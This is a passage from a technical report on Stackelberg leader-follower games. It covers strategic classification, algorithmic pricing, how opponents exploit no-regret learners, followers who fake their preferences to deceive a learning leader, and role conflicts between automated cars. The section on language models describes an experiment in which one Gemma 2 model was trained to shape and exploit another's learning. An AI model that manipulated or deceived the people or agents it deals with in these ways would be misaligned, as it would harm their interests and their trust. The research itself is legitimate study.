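People might resist more in other settings. In the market experiments by Huck and colleagues, followers gave up money to punish leaders who took too much. The participants here could not see the machine's actions or costs, so they could not know that it was gaining at their expense. They also received a fixed $2, whatever the size of the bar. Someone who knew the machine was learning from their behaviour could have tried to manipulate it. Chasnov and colleagues recognise that each side could keep trying to reason one level above the other, but did not see this happen.

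### When people adapt to a decision rule

A bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, whether or not they become more likely to repay. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. They usually treat the decision-maker as the leader, who publishes a rule, and the people affected as followers, who adjust to it.

Zrnic and colleagues show that the decision-maker can choose either role by changing how often it updates. If it updates much less often than people do, learning leads to the equilibrium in which the decision-maker goes first. If it updates much more often, people go first. The second result assumes that people do about as well in the long run as they would with the best single choice, given how the decision-maker would react to it. An ordinary no-regret learner can't be expected to do this. It is only guaranteed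 to do about as well in the long run as the best fixed action would have done against the same opponent moves, so it can ignore how its own choices affect the opponent.

A simple linear case shows why the order matters. Suppose that a decision-maker predicts an outcome y from one feature x, such as a test score. Before anyone tries to influence the prediction, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals βx plus random noise with variance σ², where β is positive. The decision-maker predicts θx and wants to minimise half the average squared error. People want high predictions, and they can all raise x by the same amount μ, up to a limit B, without changing y. The decision-maker's loss is then

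$$L(\mu,\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{(\beta-\theta)^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^2\theta^2}{2}.$$

If the decision-maker leads with a positive θ, people raise x by the full amount B, because a higher x always gives them a higher prediction. Minimising the loss with μ = B gives θ = β/(1 + B²), so people gain Bθ = βB/(1 + B²).

If people lead, they know that the decision-maker will respond to a shift of μ by choosing θ = β/(1 + μ²). Their gain is therefore βμ/(1 + μ²), which rises until μ = 1 and then falls. A bigger shift makes the feature less useful, so the decision-maker gives it less weight. When B is greater than 1, people gain the most by choosing μ = 1.

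With β = 1 and B = 3, the two orders give these results.

| Who leads | Shift in x | Weight θ | People's gain | Decision-maker's loss above σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides prefer the people to lead, as they do for any B greater than 1. The order makes no difference when B is 1 or less. The decision-maker gains nothing here by leading, even compared with simultaneous choice, because the outcome when it leads is also a Nash equilibrium. When people lead, they have a reason to hold back, and the decision-maker benefits from a feature that still carries information.

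This argument treats the population as a single player. One applicant among a million has almost no effect on how the decision-maker retrains its rule, so they would still do best to raise their own score as far as possible. If everyone did that, the result would be the same as when the decision-maker leads. But some groups do act together. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers who sometimes logged off in large numbers, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

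The preference for people leading extends at least partly beyond the linear case. For logistic regression, a standard method of sorting cases into two classes, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better when people could change their features a lot and few cases were truly positive. The difference disappeared when people could change little or most cases were positive.

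The two sides may compete over how fast each updates. In the linear case, the decision-maker is happy to update faster and follow. If both sides preferred to lead, each would want to update more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Online shops already differ in how quickly they can respond to each other. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that market. Two changed prices within the hour, one once a day, and two once a week, early on Sunday. The fastest firms responded quickly when slower rivals changed their prices.

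For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. That fits the earlier example of price leadership, with the slow retailers as leaders. A retailer that can only change its prices on Sunday has to keep them for a week, so it has a reason to choose prices that its faster rivals won't undercut too far. But the five retailers may also differ in other ways, such as customer loyalty, so these prices alone do not show how much of the gap is due to speed.

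Brown and MacKay estimate the effect with a model fitted to the average prices and market shares in their data. Compared with simultaneous pricing, the differences in technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4%. The fast firms gain most. The model also predicts that firms will choose different speeds, since each earns more when its speed differs from its rival's. The slow firm may accept its role because a price leader gains too.

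When two sellers both follow, prices can climb to absurd levels. Brown and MacKay mention a book on Amazon for which one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the price reached nearly $24 million. Both algorithms responded reliably, but neither set its price independently, so the prices had no anchor.

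A fast seller can also lead if it commits to how it will respond. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose algorithm reprices faster than its rival and follows the same rule over several periods. The firm chooses the rule that earns it the most, given that the rival will do whatever is best for itself. As in the third cursor experiment, the faster party sets the terms and the other responds to them.

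Brown and MacKay's model produces prices well above the competitive level even when the rival cares only about its immediate profit and could not take part in a cartel. The algorithmic firm can earn more, and consumers can end up worse off, than under full collusion. When they simulated a rival that set its prices with a learning rule, play quickly converged to the same outcome. A regulator looking for an agreement between the two firms would not find one, because only one of them has to adopt the strategy.

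## How learners in either role can be exploited

In Brown and MacKay's pricing model, a firm profits from its rival's response, and in the cursor experiments a machine steered people by adjusting its own response rule. Game theorists have worked out how much a player can gain by anticipating how the other side learns, and how a learner can limit its losses. Their results cover learners in both roles, starting with the no-regret learners of the last section.

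### What no-regret learning guarantees

Suppose that over T rounds the opponent plays a₁, …, a_T and the learner plays b₁, …, b_T. The learner's regret is how far its total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned:

$$\text{Regret}=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

An algorithm is no-regret if its average expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative weights, a popular example, keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays actions with higher totals more often.

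Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an opponent who knows both sides' payoffs can get from a no-regret learner. Let V be the opponent's Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get in a single round by committing first to a mix of actions. Suppose the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions matches or beats against every opponent move. Then for any ε > 0, the opponent can guarantee a total of at least (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, where o(T) is a term that becomes negligible compared with T as T grows. The opponent can do this without knowing which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

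To exploit a learner, the opponent only has to keep playing a mixed strategy close to its best commitment. In the row and column game from the first section, the row player can play a with probability 0.49 in every round. Each time the column player replies with c, its regret grows by 0.02. Since its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the share of rounds in which it plays c must shrink to zero. The row player's average payoff therefore approaches 2.49, although neither player announced a commitment.

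### A hundred rounds against a common algorithm

The opponent can do better than V against some algorithms. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose running total is well behind another's. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT behind another's, and mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Several standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based.

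Their example is the game below, here with one small payoff set to 0.1. The opponent picks the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent gets −2. If it commits to Bottom exactly half the time, Right is a best response, but the opponent then gets 2 and −2 equally often, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

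Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total and chooses Left in a tie. Multiplicative weights behaves similarly once the totals are far apart.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
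| 1–50 | Top | Left | 5, −50, 0 | 0 |
| 51–56 | Bottom | Left | −1, −44, 0 | 0 |
| 57–100 | Bottom | Right | −45, 0, 0 | 88 |

During the first 50 rounds, the opponent earns nothing, but it drives Middle's total down to −50. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Middle immediately becomes the learner's best action, but Middle's total takes another 50 rounds to recover. Meanwhile, the learner plays Right and the opponent collects 2 a round. The opponent averages 0.88 over the hundred rounds, and this average approaches 0.9 as both halves get longer.

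The opponent needs to know roughly when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 100, Middle's total would become the highest and the opponent would lose 2 a round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, mention a similar result for repeated contracts, where uncertainty about the horizon can shrink the steering party's advantage.

Even with a known horizon, the best plan can be hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, construct a family of games for which, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within cT of the payoff from the best sequence of single actions, for some constant c > 0. They prove this for any fixed deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough. But this is a worst-case result about near-optimal plans, so it gives a learner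 little protection against simple profitable plans like the one above.

### Swap regret

The learner in the example has almost no regret. It earns −1 in total, while the best single action would have earned 0. But in the 44 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 44 more. Swap regret counts losses of this kind by letting a different replacement stand in for each action:

$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

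where π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Here the best rule replaces Right with Middle, which gains 44, and Left with Right, which gains 1. The learner's regret is 1 and its swap regret is 45.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get no more than VT + o(T) against an algorithm whose expected swap regret grows more slowly than T. The opponent's moves in the rounds where the learner played some action b form a mix. Unless those rounds are a negligible share of the game, b must be close to a best response to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing b with another action, and its swap regret would be large. The opponent therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mix, which is at most V per round on average.

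The same ceiling applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret. It also applies in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give the example of a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's record. The kicker's total gain above the value of the game must grow more slowly than the number of kicks, T. But if the goalkeeper's learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, a kicker who knows the update rule can still gain an amount that grows like √T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random errors in the goalkeeper's records don't necessarily prevent this.

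No-swap-regret learning limits what the opponent can gain from steering the learner, but the opponent still gets its Stackelberg value. The column player in the first game has this protection because it has only two actions, yet it ends up with about half a point instead of the 1 point it would get from simultaneous play. The protection can also fail if the learner has private information that affects its payoffs. The learner then needs a stronger property called no-polytope-swap-regret.

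### Teaching a leader the wrong commitment

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn about them by trying different commitments and watching the responses. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who responds as if it had other preferences. In one version of the paper's example, the leader picks the row and the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

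| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

If the leader plays row 1 with probability x, the follower expects 1 − x from column 1 and 0.2 from column 2. An honest follower chooses column 1 as long as x is at most 0.8. The leader learns this and commits to x = 0.8, which gives the leader a payoff of 0.8 and the follower 0.2.

Now suppose the follower acts as though column 2 gave it 0.9. It then chooses column 1 only when x is at most 0.1, so the leader learns to commit to x = 0.1. The leader's payoff falls to 0.1 and the follower's rises to 0.9. The deception lowers the follower's payoff while the leader is still experimenting. If the leader tries x = 0.5, for example, the follower has to choose column 2 and get 0.2, when column 1 would have given it 0.5. The follower still gains overall if the final commitment lasts long enough.

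The leader's protection is its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about a given outcome by consistently acting as if it had some fixed set of payoffs if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. In the example, the follower can always choose column 2, which makes the leader's maximin payoff 0, so the leader has almost no protection.

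The row player in the first game is safer because playing a guarantees it at least 1. If the column player is honest, it gets 0.5 and the row player gets 2.5. If the column player pretends that c always gives it 0.9, the row player learns to play a only 10% of the time, which raises the column player's payoff to 0.9 and lowers the row player's to 2.1. The column player has no reason to push the row player down to 1, because the column player's highest possible payoff comes when the row player plays b and the column player plays d, and the row player still gets 2 in that case.

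A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can compute in polynomial time which fake preferences would benefit it most. It can also, with an arbitrarily small loss to itself, choose fake preferences that give the leader only one best commitment. The leader can't detect the deception by checking whether the follower's responses are consistent, because a follower that really had those preferences would respond the same way.

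One defence is for the leader to decide in advance how it will treat each kind of follower, allowing for the possibility that one kind will imitate another. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models a leader who commits to such a policy. Suppose the row player knows that some column players have the payoffs in the original table and that others really get 0.9 from c. If it treats each kind in the way that would be best if followers were honest, the first kind will imitate the second. The row player's best policy here is to ignore the responses and use one mix for everyone.

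Playing action *a* with probability 0.1 earns the row player 2.1 from either kind. Playing it with probability 0.5 earns 2.5 from the first kind but only 0.5 from the second, so the higher probability is better only if more than 80% of column players are of the first kind. If the two kinds are equally common, the row player gets 2.1 from a commitment that followers can't manipulate, which is 0.2 less than the 2.3 it would average if followers responded honestly.

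### When one side knows more

The deceptive follower above plans ahead, while the leader takes its responses at face value. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) lets both players plan ahead. The game is drawn from a distribution that both players know, and they play it for T rounds. Player 1 knows which game it is. Player 2 gets a signal that identifies the game with probability p and is otherwise an independent draw from the same distribution. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole interaction, and the paper looks for pairs of algorithms in which, as T grows, neither player could raise its average payoff by switching. It assumes that neither player has a weakly dominated action.

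For every distribution of games, there is an equilibrium in which the informed player, player 1, gets an average payoff that approaches at least its Stackelberg value in whichever game is drawn. In this equilibrium, player 1 plays its best commitment in every round, and player 2 uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Player 1 can't gain by switching, because no algorithm earns more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner.

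Player 2 has no such assurance. For any p* below 1, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a distribution for which player 2's average payoff falls short of its expected Stackelberg value in every equilibrium whenever p is at most p*. The shortfall doesn't vanish however long the players interact. Even a signal that is right 99% of the time may therefore not be enough for player 2 to get its Stackelberg value.

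The construction uses two games in which player 2 has the same payoffs, so player 2 can learn which game it is playing only from player 1's behaviour. Player 2 would have to lead differently in each game to reach its Stackelberg value. But player 1 prefers the first game's outcome in both games, so it does better by always behaving as if they were playing the first.

In one equilibrium of a variant of the construction, player 2 can identify the game with certainty but can't use that knowledge to get its Stackelberg value, because doing so would give player 1 a reason to stop revealing the game. Player 2 can reach its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium if it learns the game from evidence that player 1 doesn't control. For an AI system in a negotiation, that would be a reason to value information about the other side's preferences that doesn't come from the other side's behaviour.

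The less informed side doesn't always lose. Earlier studies found that uninformed leaders could learn to reach their Stackelberg value, but those studies generally assumed followers who best-respond each round without thinking ahead. If neither player starts fully informed, the less informed player can gain the advantage, because a player whose payoffs differ clearly between the possible games may identify the right one after a single round. For any two signal precisions below 1, there is a distribution over games in which the better-informed player falls short of its Stackelberg value in every equilibrium, and another in which the less informed player does.

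### When both sides are still learning

*Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) models a leader and a follower who don't try to manipulate each other, but whose learning still interferes. In each round the leader acts, the follower sees the action and responds, and each receives a noisy payoff that the other can't see. One of the paper's examples is a user who tries different ways of prompting a chatbot while the chatbot adapts to the user.

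For any pair of learning algorithms, there is a game with two actions per player in which at least one player falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. The proof uses two games that differ in a single number.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6, δ | 0.2, then 0 in game 1 or 2δ in game 2 |
| a₂ | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In game 1, the follower's best response to a₁ is b₁, so the leader should choose a₁, which gives the leader 0.6. In game 2, the follower's best response to a₁ is b₂, so the leader should choose a₂, which gives the follower 0.6. If δ is small compared with 1/√T, the players can't reliably tell the games apart in T rounds, so they behave much the same in both.

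Suppose they play a₁ with b₁ in a share s of rounds and a₂ with b₁ in the rest. The leader falls short by 0.1(1 − s) per round in game 1, and the follower by about 0.6s per round in game 2. The larger of these shortfalls is smallest at s = 1/7, where it is still about 0.086 per round. A tiny difference in the follower's payoffs decides which action is best for the leader, so errors that barely affect the follower can cause the leader a large loss.

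Both sides can also lose in a game that is easy to learn. In another of their examples the payoffs are as follows.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| a₂ | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Both players do best when the leader plays a₁ and the follower plays b₁. Suppose each player tries its actions equally often for a while, then commits to the one with the highest average payoff. If the leader finishes experimenting first, the follower is still alternating between b₁ and b₂, so the leader averages 0.4 from a₁ and 0.45 from a₂, and commits to a₂. The follower later settles on b₁, and from then on each player gets 0.1 less per round than it would from a₁ and b₁.

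The leader can remedy this by waiting until the follower has mostly settled and ignoring anything observed earlier. Donahue and colleagues show that this keeps both players' total shortfall over T rounds to about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, when measured against a slightly lower target that allows for small mistakes by the other side. No pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in general. Over a million rounds, the shortfall is around 10,000, or 1% of a payoff unit per round, ignoring constant factors. The rate falls to about √T if the players agree on which outcomes are substantially different, even if they disagree about which are better.

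Gerstgrasser and colleagues also judge the leader's commitments by what happens after the followers have adapted. They warn that counting payoffs from the adjustment period can favour a commitment that does worse later. With this method, a simulated shopping platform learned rules for which sellers to display that raised average consumer surplus by 8.4% over the best fixed price cap.

### Tests with language models

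In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could exploit another's learning. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on repeated two-action games. One copy, the learner, updated after every 20 rounds and treated its opponent as part of the environment. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only once every five learner updates, so its training rewarded it for influencing how the learner changed.

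The table compares the average payoffs per round after training with the highest long-run average that anyone could get against a no-regret learner in the same game.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent | Most possible against a no-regret learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
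| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the shaper got almost exactly what a Stackelberg leader would get by committing to go straight. In the other two games, it got far more than it could have got against a no-regret learner. The learner earned 0.10 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, when it would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Ordinary reinforcement learning evidently did not give this model the no-regret property, so the ceilings that Deng and colleagues proved did not apply.

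Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect. The shaper also succeeded against learners that began with quite different tendencies to cooperate. But the experiments used one small model, which chose single-word actions and could not talk to its opponent. The size of the losses is therefore weak evidence of how much larger agents would lose.

The same method helped both sides in a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each has a safer option that doesn't require the other's cooperation. Pairs of ordinary learners usually settled on the safer option and had an average payoff of 1.30, while a shaper and its opponent averaged 3.96 each. A learner that no opponent could influence would also have missed this benefit.

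In some games, a player can fully protect itself from exploitation by ignoring what the opponent does. The trained learner would have avoided its average loss of 0.99 in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin every round, but it would have given up any chance of profiting from a predictable opponent. In other games, an opponent can exploit a fixed strategy. Agents that adjust too little can also keep losing in the same way. In the groups of agents that Shi and colleagues tested, payoff gaps between different models appeared in the first round and persisted for all ten, even though the agents saw every result and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round.

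Language models can also be the learning leader. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes an agent for hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, that measures how another player is likely to respond to different statements and then chooses the statement with the best expected result. The agent performed better than other agents in three such games. A player who knew about the measurements would have the same incentive to fake its responses as the follower in Birmpas and colleagues' model.

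Developers might be able to train a model directly to have low swap regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes a training objective that penalises swap regret, and proves that optimising it leads a minimal version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reproduce the structure of a no-swap-regret algorithm. The proof covers only a single layer, so developers would still have to test whether a full-sized agent trained this way resists a shaper. Even if it did, an opponent able to commit could still get its own Stackelberg value.

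## Assigning the lead between vehicles, and crashes when both claim it

Exploiting a learner takes many rounds. Two drivers at a merge have a few seconds and may never meet again, so each has to lead or follow without first learning how the other behaves.

Early game-theoretic planners for automated cars always made the automated car the leader. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that learned a reward function from human driving data and used it to predict how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make. Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a similar planner in 2019. Geary and colleagues point out that both planners rely on the human driver to accept the follower's role.

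### Cars that expect others to make way

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes planners of this kind, which make the Stackelberg leader's calculation with costs in place of payoffs. This makes a car less timid. A planner that assumes the car beside it will hold its speed has to wait for a gap, even if the other driver would readily slow down to make one. But Sun and colleagues observed that the newer planners made cars aggressive. The cars cut people off or inched forward at intersections to go first. Minimising only the car's own cost does not discourage this if the planner predicts that the other driver will brake.

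These planners also treat a plan as fixed when it isn't. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, each plan covers one second, but the car follows only the first tenth of a second before planning again. The driver in the next lane sees the car's motion but can't be sure it will follow the rest of the plan.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}}+\lambda\,\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

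Here C_R^self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost, C_H^alt is the driver's cost in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much weight the car gives to the inconvenience it causes. Suppose merging ahead costs the car 1 and the driver 5, merging behind costs the car 3 and the driver 2, and the driver's alternative cost is also 2. A selfish car merges ahead. For a courteous car, merging ahead costs 1 + 3λ and merging behind costs 3, so it merges behind if λ is more than 2/3.

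In the simulations, cars with a higher λ left a larger gap when they merged, and the human driver braked less. When the human driver started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left. Sun and colleagues found that the courtesy term brought predicted paths closer to those of real drivers in a public data set.

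The alternative with which a courteous car's behavior is compared can decide who goes first. In one scenario, a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car that is going straight. If the alternative is an empty road, or a car that does everything it can to help, the courteous car slows down and lets the driver go. If the alternative is a car that keeps its current speed, the courteous car goes first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. With a very generous alternative, people may learn to take advantage of cars that always yield.

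### When both cars lead or both follow

Courtesy changes the planner's objective, but the planner still assumes the human driver will follow. Geary and colleagues examine what happens when that assumption is wrong, using the lane change from the start of this report. Each cell below gives car 1's reward, car 2's reward, and the average time the two cars took to finish in simulation.

| | Car 2 yields | Car 2 continues |
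|---|---|---|
| Car 1 merges ahead | 1, 0 (6.25 s) | Bad for both (9.89 s) |
| Car 1 merges behind | Bad for both (10.0 s) | 0, 1 (4.87 s) |

The cars averaged 6.25 seconds when both treated car 1 as the leader and 4.87 seconds when both treated car 2 as the leader. When both acted as leaders, the average was 9.89 seconds. This case resembles a negotiation in which both sides are bound to demands that cannot both be met. When both acted as followers, the average was 10.0 seconds.

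Geary and colleagues stopped each run after 10 seconds and gave that score to any run in which the cars collided or failed to finish. The average of 10.0 when both cars followed therefore means that every run failed, and the average of 9.89 when both led means that almost every run did. These averages are closer to failure rates than to measures of delay. Even when the cars agreed on their roles, car 1 could still hit car 2 if it tried to merge ahead when car 2 had started in front.

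Each simulated car had the other's exact position and replanned every 0.4 seconds, but it never revised its assumption about which car was leading. Each plan included a predicted path for the other car, which the software discarded. Comparing that prediction with the path the other car took would probably have exposed the conflict early.

### Giving each car a stake in the other's success

Geary and colleagues see two ways to prevent role conflict. The cars can negotiate their roles beforehand, or designers can change the rewards so that the cars reach the same outcome whoever leads. They pursue the second option by having each car count part of the other's reward as its own:

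$$r_i^*=(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i+\alpha_i\,r_j.$$

Car i's altruism is a number α_i between 0 and 1. In the lane-change game, car i gets 1 − α_i from going first and α_i from letting the other car go first, so it prefers to go first if α_i is below 1/2. If each car's altruism is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both cars prefer to go first in a quarter of pairings, and both prefer to let the other go in another quarter. Geary and colleagues call the combined share the area of conflict. It is 0.5 in this case and 1 without altruism.

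Their preferred version, augmented altruism, also allows for the other car's altruism:

$$r_i^*=\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1-\alpha_i\alpha_j}.$$

Augmented altruism lowers the area of conflict to about 0.386, but the share of pairings in which both cars prefer to go first rises from 0.25 to 0.386. The formula implies that the cars never both prefer to let the other go, so these pairings account for all of the remaining conflict. If two cars have the same altruism α, going first is worth 1/(1 + α) to each and going second is worth α/(1 + α), so both prefer to go first whenever α is below 1. If each car then plans as leader, augmented altruism reduces stalemates but makes collisions more likely.

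The formula also requires each car to have the other's altruism level. Two cars with that information could instead follow the rule that the more altruistic one yields, which would leave only exact ties to settle.

In *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, Geary and Gouk (2020) simulated lane changes at 25 combinations of altruism values. They found conflict in 13 combinations with the basic formula and 9 with the augmented one, both close to the predicted shares.

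Geary and colleagues then had 11 people drive a simulated car with a keyboard, next to an automated car that was either aggressive or passive. They told participants before each run to drive "as if in a rush" or "considerately". Considerate participants consistently let the automated car finish ahead, while participants in a rush finished ahead of the passive car. When a participant in a rush met the aggressive car, they crashed. The two cars could not both yield in this experiment, because the automated car changed its behaviour only if the participant was in front. The experiment is also weak evidence that drivers are altruistic, since the participants were following instructions.

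In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers told the same participants that the automated car would be more or less aggressive than they were, although it was passive every time. People who expected a more aggressive car merged behind it, and people who expected a less aggressive one merged ahead. This is evidence that people choose their role according to what they expect of the other driver. Geary and colleagues take it as support for augmented altruism, in which the other car's altruism matters, but that support is weaker because a purely selfish driver would also follow a car that seemed sure not to yield and merge ahead of one that seemed sure to yield.

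### Two leaders on physical cars

In September 2026, *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* reported tests of role conflict on one-tenth-scale cars approaching an intersection. At each step, the controller predicts the next 1.5 seconds for each of several accelerations and compares them on speed, effort and collision risk. A fixed setting makes each car a leader or a follower.

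| Roles | Result on the physical cars |
|---|---|
| None (Nash), equal starting positions | Both stop and stay stopped |
| None (Nash), one car closer | The cars pass in turn |
| One leader, one follower | The leader goes and the follower yields |
| Two followers | Both stop |
| Two leaders | Collision |

Under Nash play, the cars stalled because neither had more reason than the other to go first. Starting one car 20 centimetres closer to the intersection was enough to break the tie. Agreeing on roles also broke the tie when the starting positions were equal.

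The paper reports that the two-leader case ended safely in simulation, with one car yielding, and attributes the physical collision to noisy estimates of position and speed. But its table lists a minimum distance of 0.023 metres between the centres of the two simulated cars. A one-tenth-scale car is roughly 0.4 metres long, so the cars must have overlapped. In every other simulated case, the centres stayed at least 1.26 metres apart. Unless the 0.023 figure is a mistake, the cars also crashed in simulation, and the conflicting settings are enough to explain the crash without sensor noise.

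A car set to lead still yielded when the other car crossed at a constant speed without responding, because its controller predicted a high collision cost. When both cars were set to lead, each controller predicted that the other car would give way, which probably kept the predicted collision cost too low for either car to stop.

A follower can also miss a chance to go. In another test, the other car approached and then braked unexpectedly. A car set to lead went through once the way was clear, but a car set to follow stayed stopped because its controller could not take the lead when the other car did not use it.

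### Flags and right-of-way rules

A flag needs no observation and almost no computation, but it works only if someone sets the two cars' flags to match. Cars from different manufacturers have no shared setting, and human drivers have no flag.

A right-of-way rule avoids this problem because both drivers work out their roles from the same facts. Geary and Gouk mention intersections where vehicles enter in order of arrival and junctions with traffic signals. A lane merge often has no such order. Even where a rule exists, drivers who arrive almost together may disagree about who was first, and a rule that rewards early arrival gives both a reason to speed up.

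*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) simulates an intersection where two cars each have an incentive to go first. Both want to get through as fast as possible, and the first to reach a line 6.5 metres before the point where their paths cross has the right of way. Until one of them reaches that line, the drivers still have to work out who will lead and who will follow.

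### Inferring the other driver's role

A car can try to infer from another car's motion whether the other driver is leading or following. According to *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024), Ran Tian and colleagues did this with Bayesian inference, and Khan and Fridovich-Keil later used a similar idea with a simplified model that a car can solve while driving.

He and colleagues describe one version of the calculation. The car starts with a probability that the other driver is leading. It predicts the other car's next position if that driver is leading and if that driver is following. When the car observes the actual position, it raises the probability of whichever role gave the better prediction.

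Suppose the predicted advance in the next interval is 2.0 metres for a leader and 1.6 metres for a follower, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. An advance of 1.9 metres is then about 2.7 times as likely for a leader as for a follower. Observing it raises the probability that the other car is the leader from 50% to 73%, and a second such observation raises it to 88%.

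Inferring a car's role from its motion works only if leaders and followers move differently early enough. Two cars that are still far from the intersection may look the same in either role, and by the time they differ there may be little room to brake. The inference also depends on the model of each role, so a distracted driver who fails to slow down looks like a leader.

Two cars can infer each other's roles correctly and still remain in conflict if both respond in the same way. Suppose two leaders each recognise that the other is leading, and both switch to following. They may then recognise each other as followers and both switch back. Switching at random helps. If each car switches with probability 1/2, exactly one switches half the time. In He and colleagues' simulations of two cars that both inferred roles, one car always started as leader and the other as follower, so this problem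 did not arise.

A better estimate of how the follower will respond does not always help the leader either. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader who plans a whole manoeuvre, gets a new estimate of the follower's response partway through, and replans. It proves that a leader with a wrong estimate can do better over the whole manoeuvre than one who knew the truth from the start.

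Replanning partly explains why a wrong estimate can do better than a correct one. The best plan for a whole manoeuvre may open with a move that sets the leader back at first and helps only if the leader carries out the rest. A leader that recalculates halfway may abandon the rest after accepting the setback, while a wrong estimate can happen to produce an opening that suits the later plan. Game theorists call a plan time-inconsistent if the leader would want to change it later even though nothing unexpected has happened. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues show that a correct estimate can also fail to give the best result for some time-consistent strategies, in which the leader responds to the current state at every step. In their simulated collision-avoidance games, wrong estimates did better often enough to matter.

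### Persuading the other driver to change roles

In the model by He and colleagues, the automated car can change the human driver's role rather than only infer it. The driver also watches the automated car and estimates its role. If the car seems to be leading, the driver becomes a follower with some probability, and if it seems to be following, the driver may take the lead.

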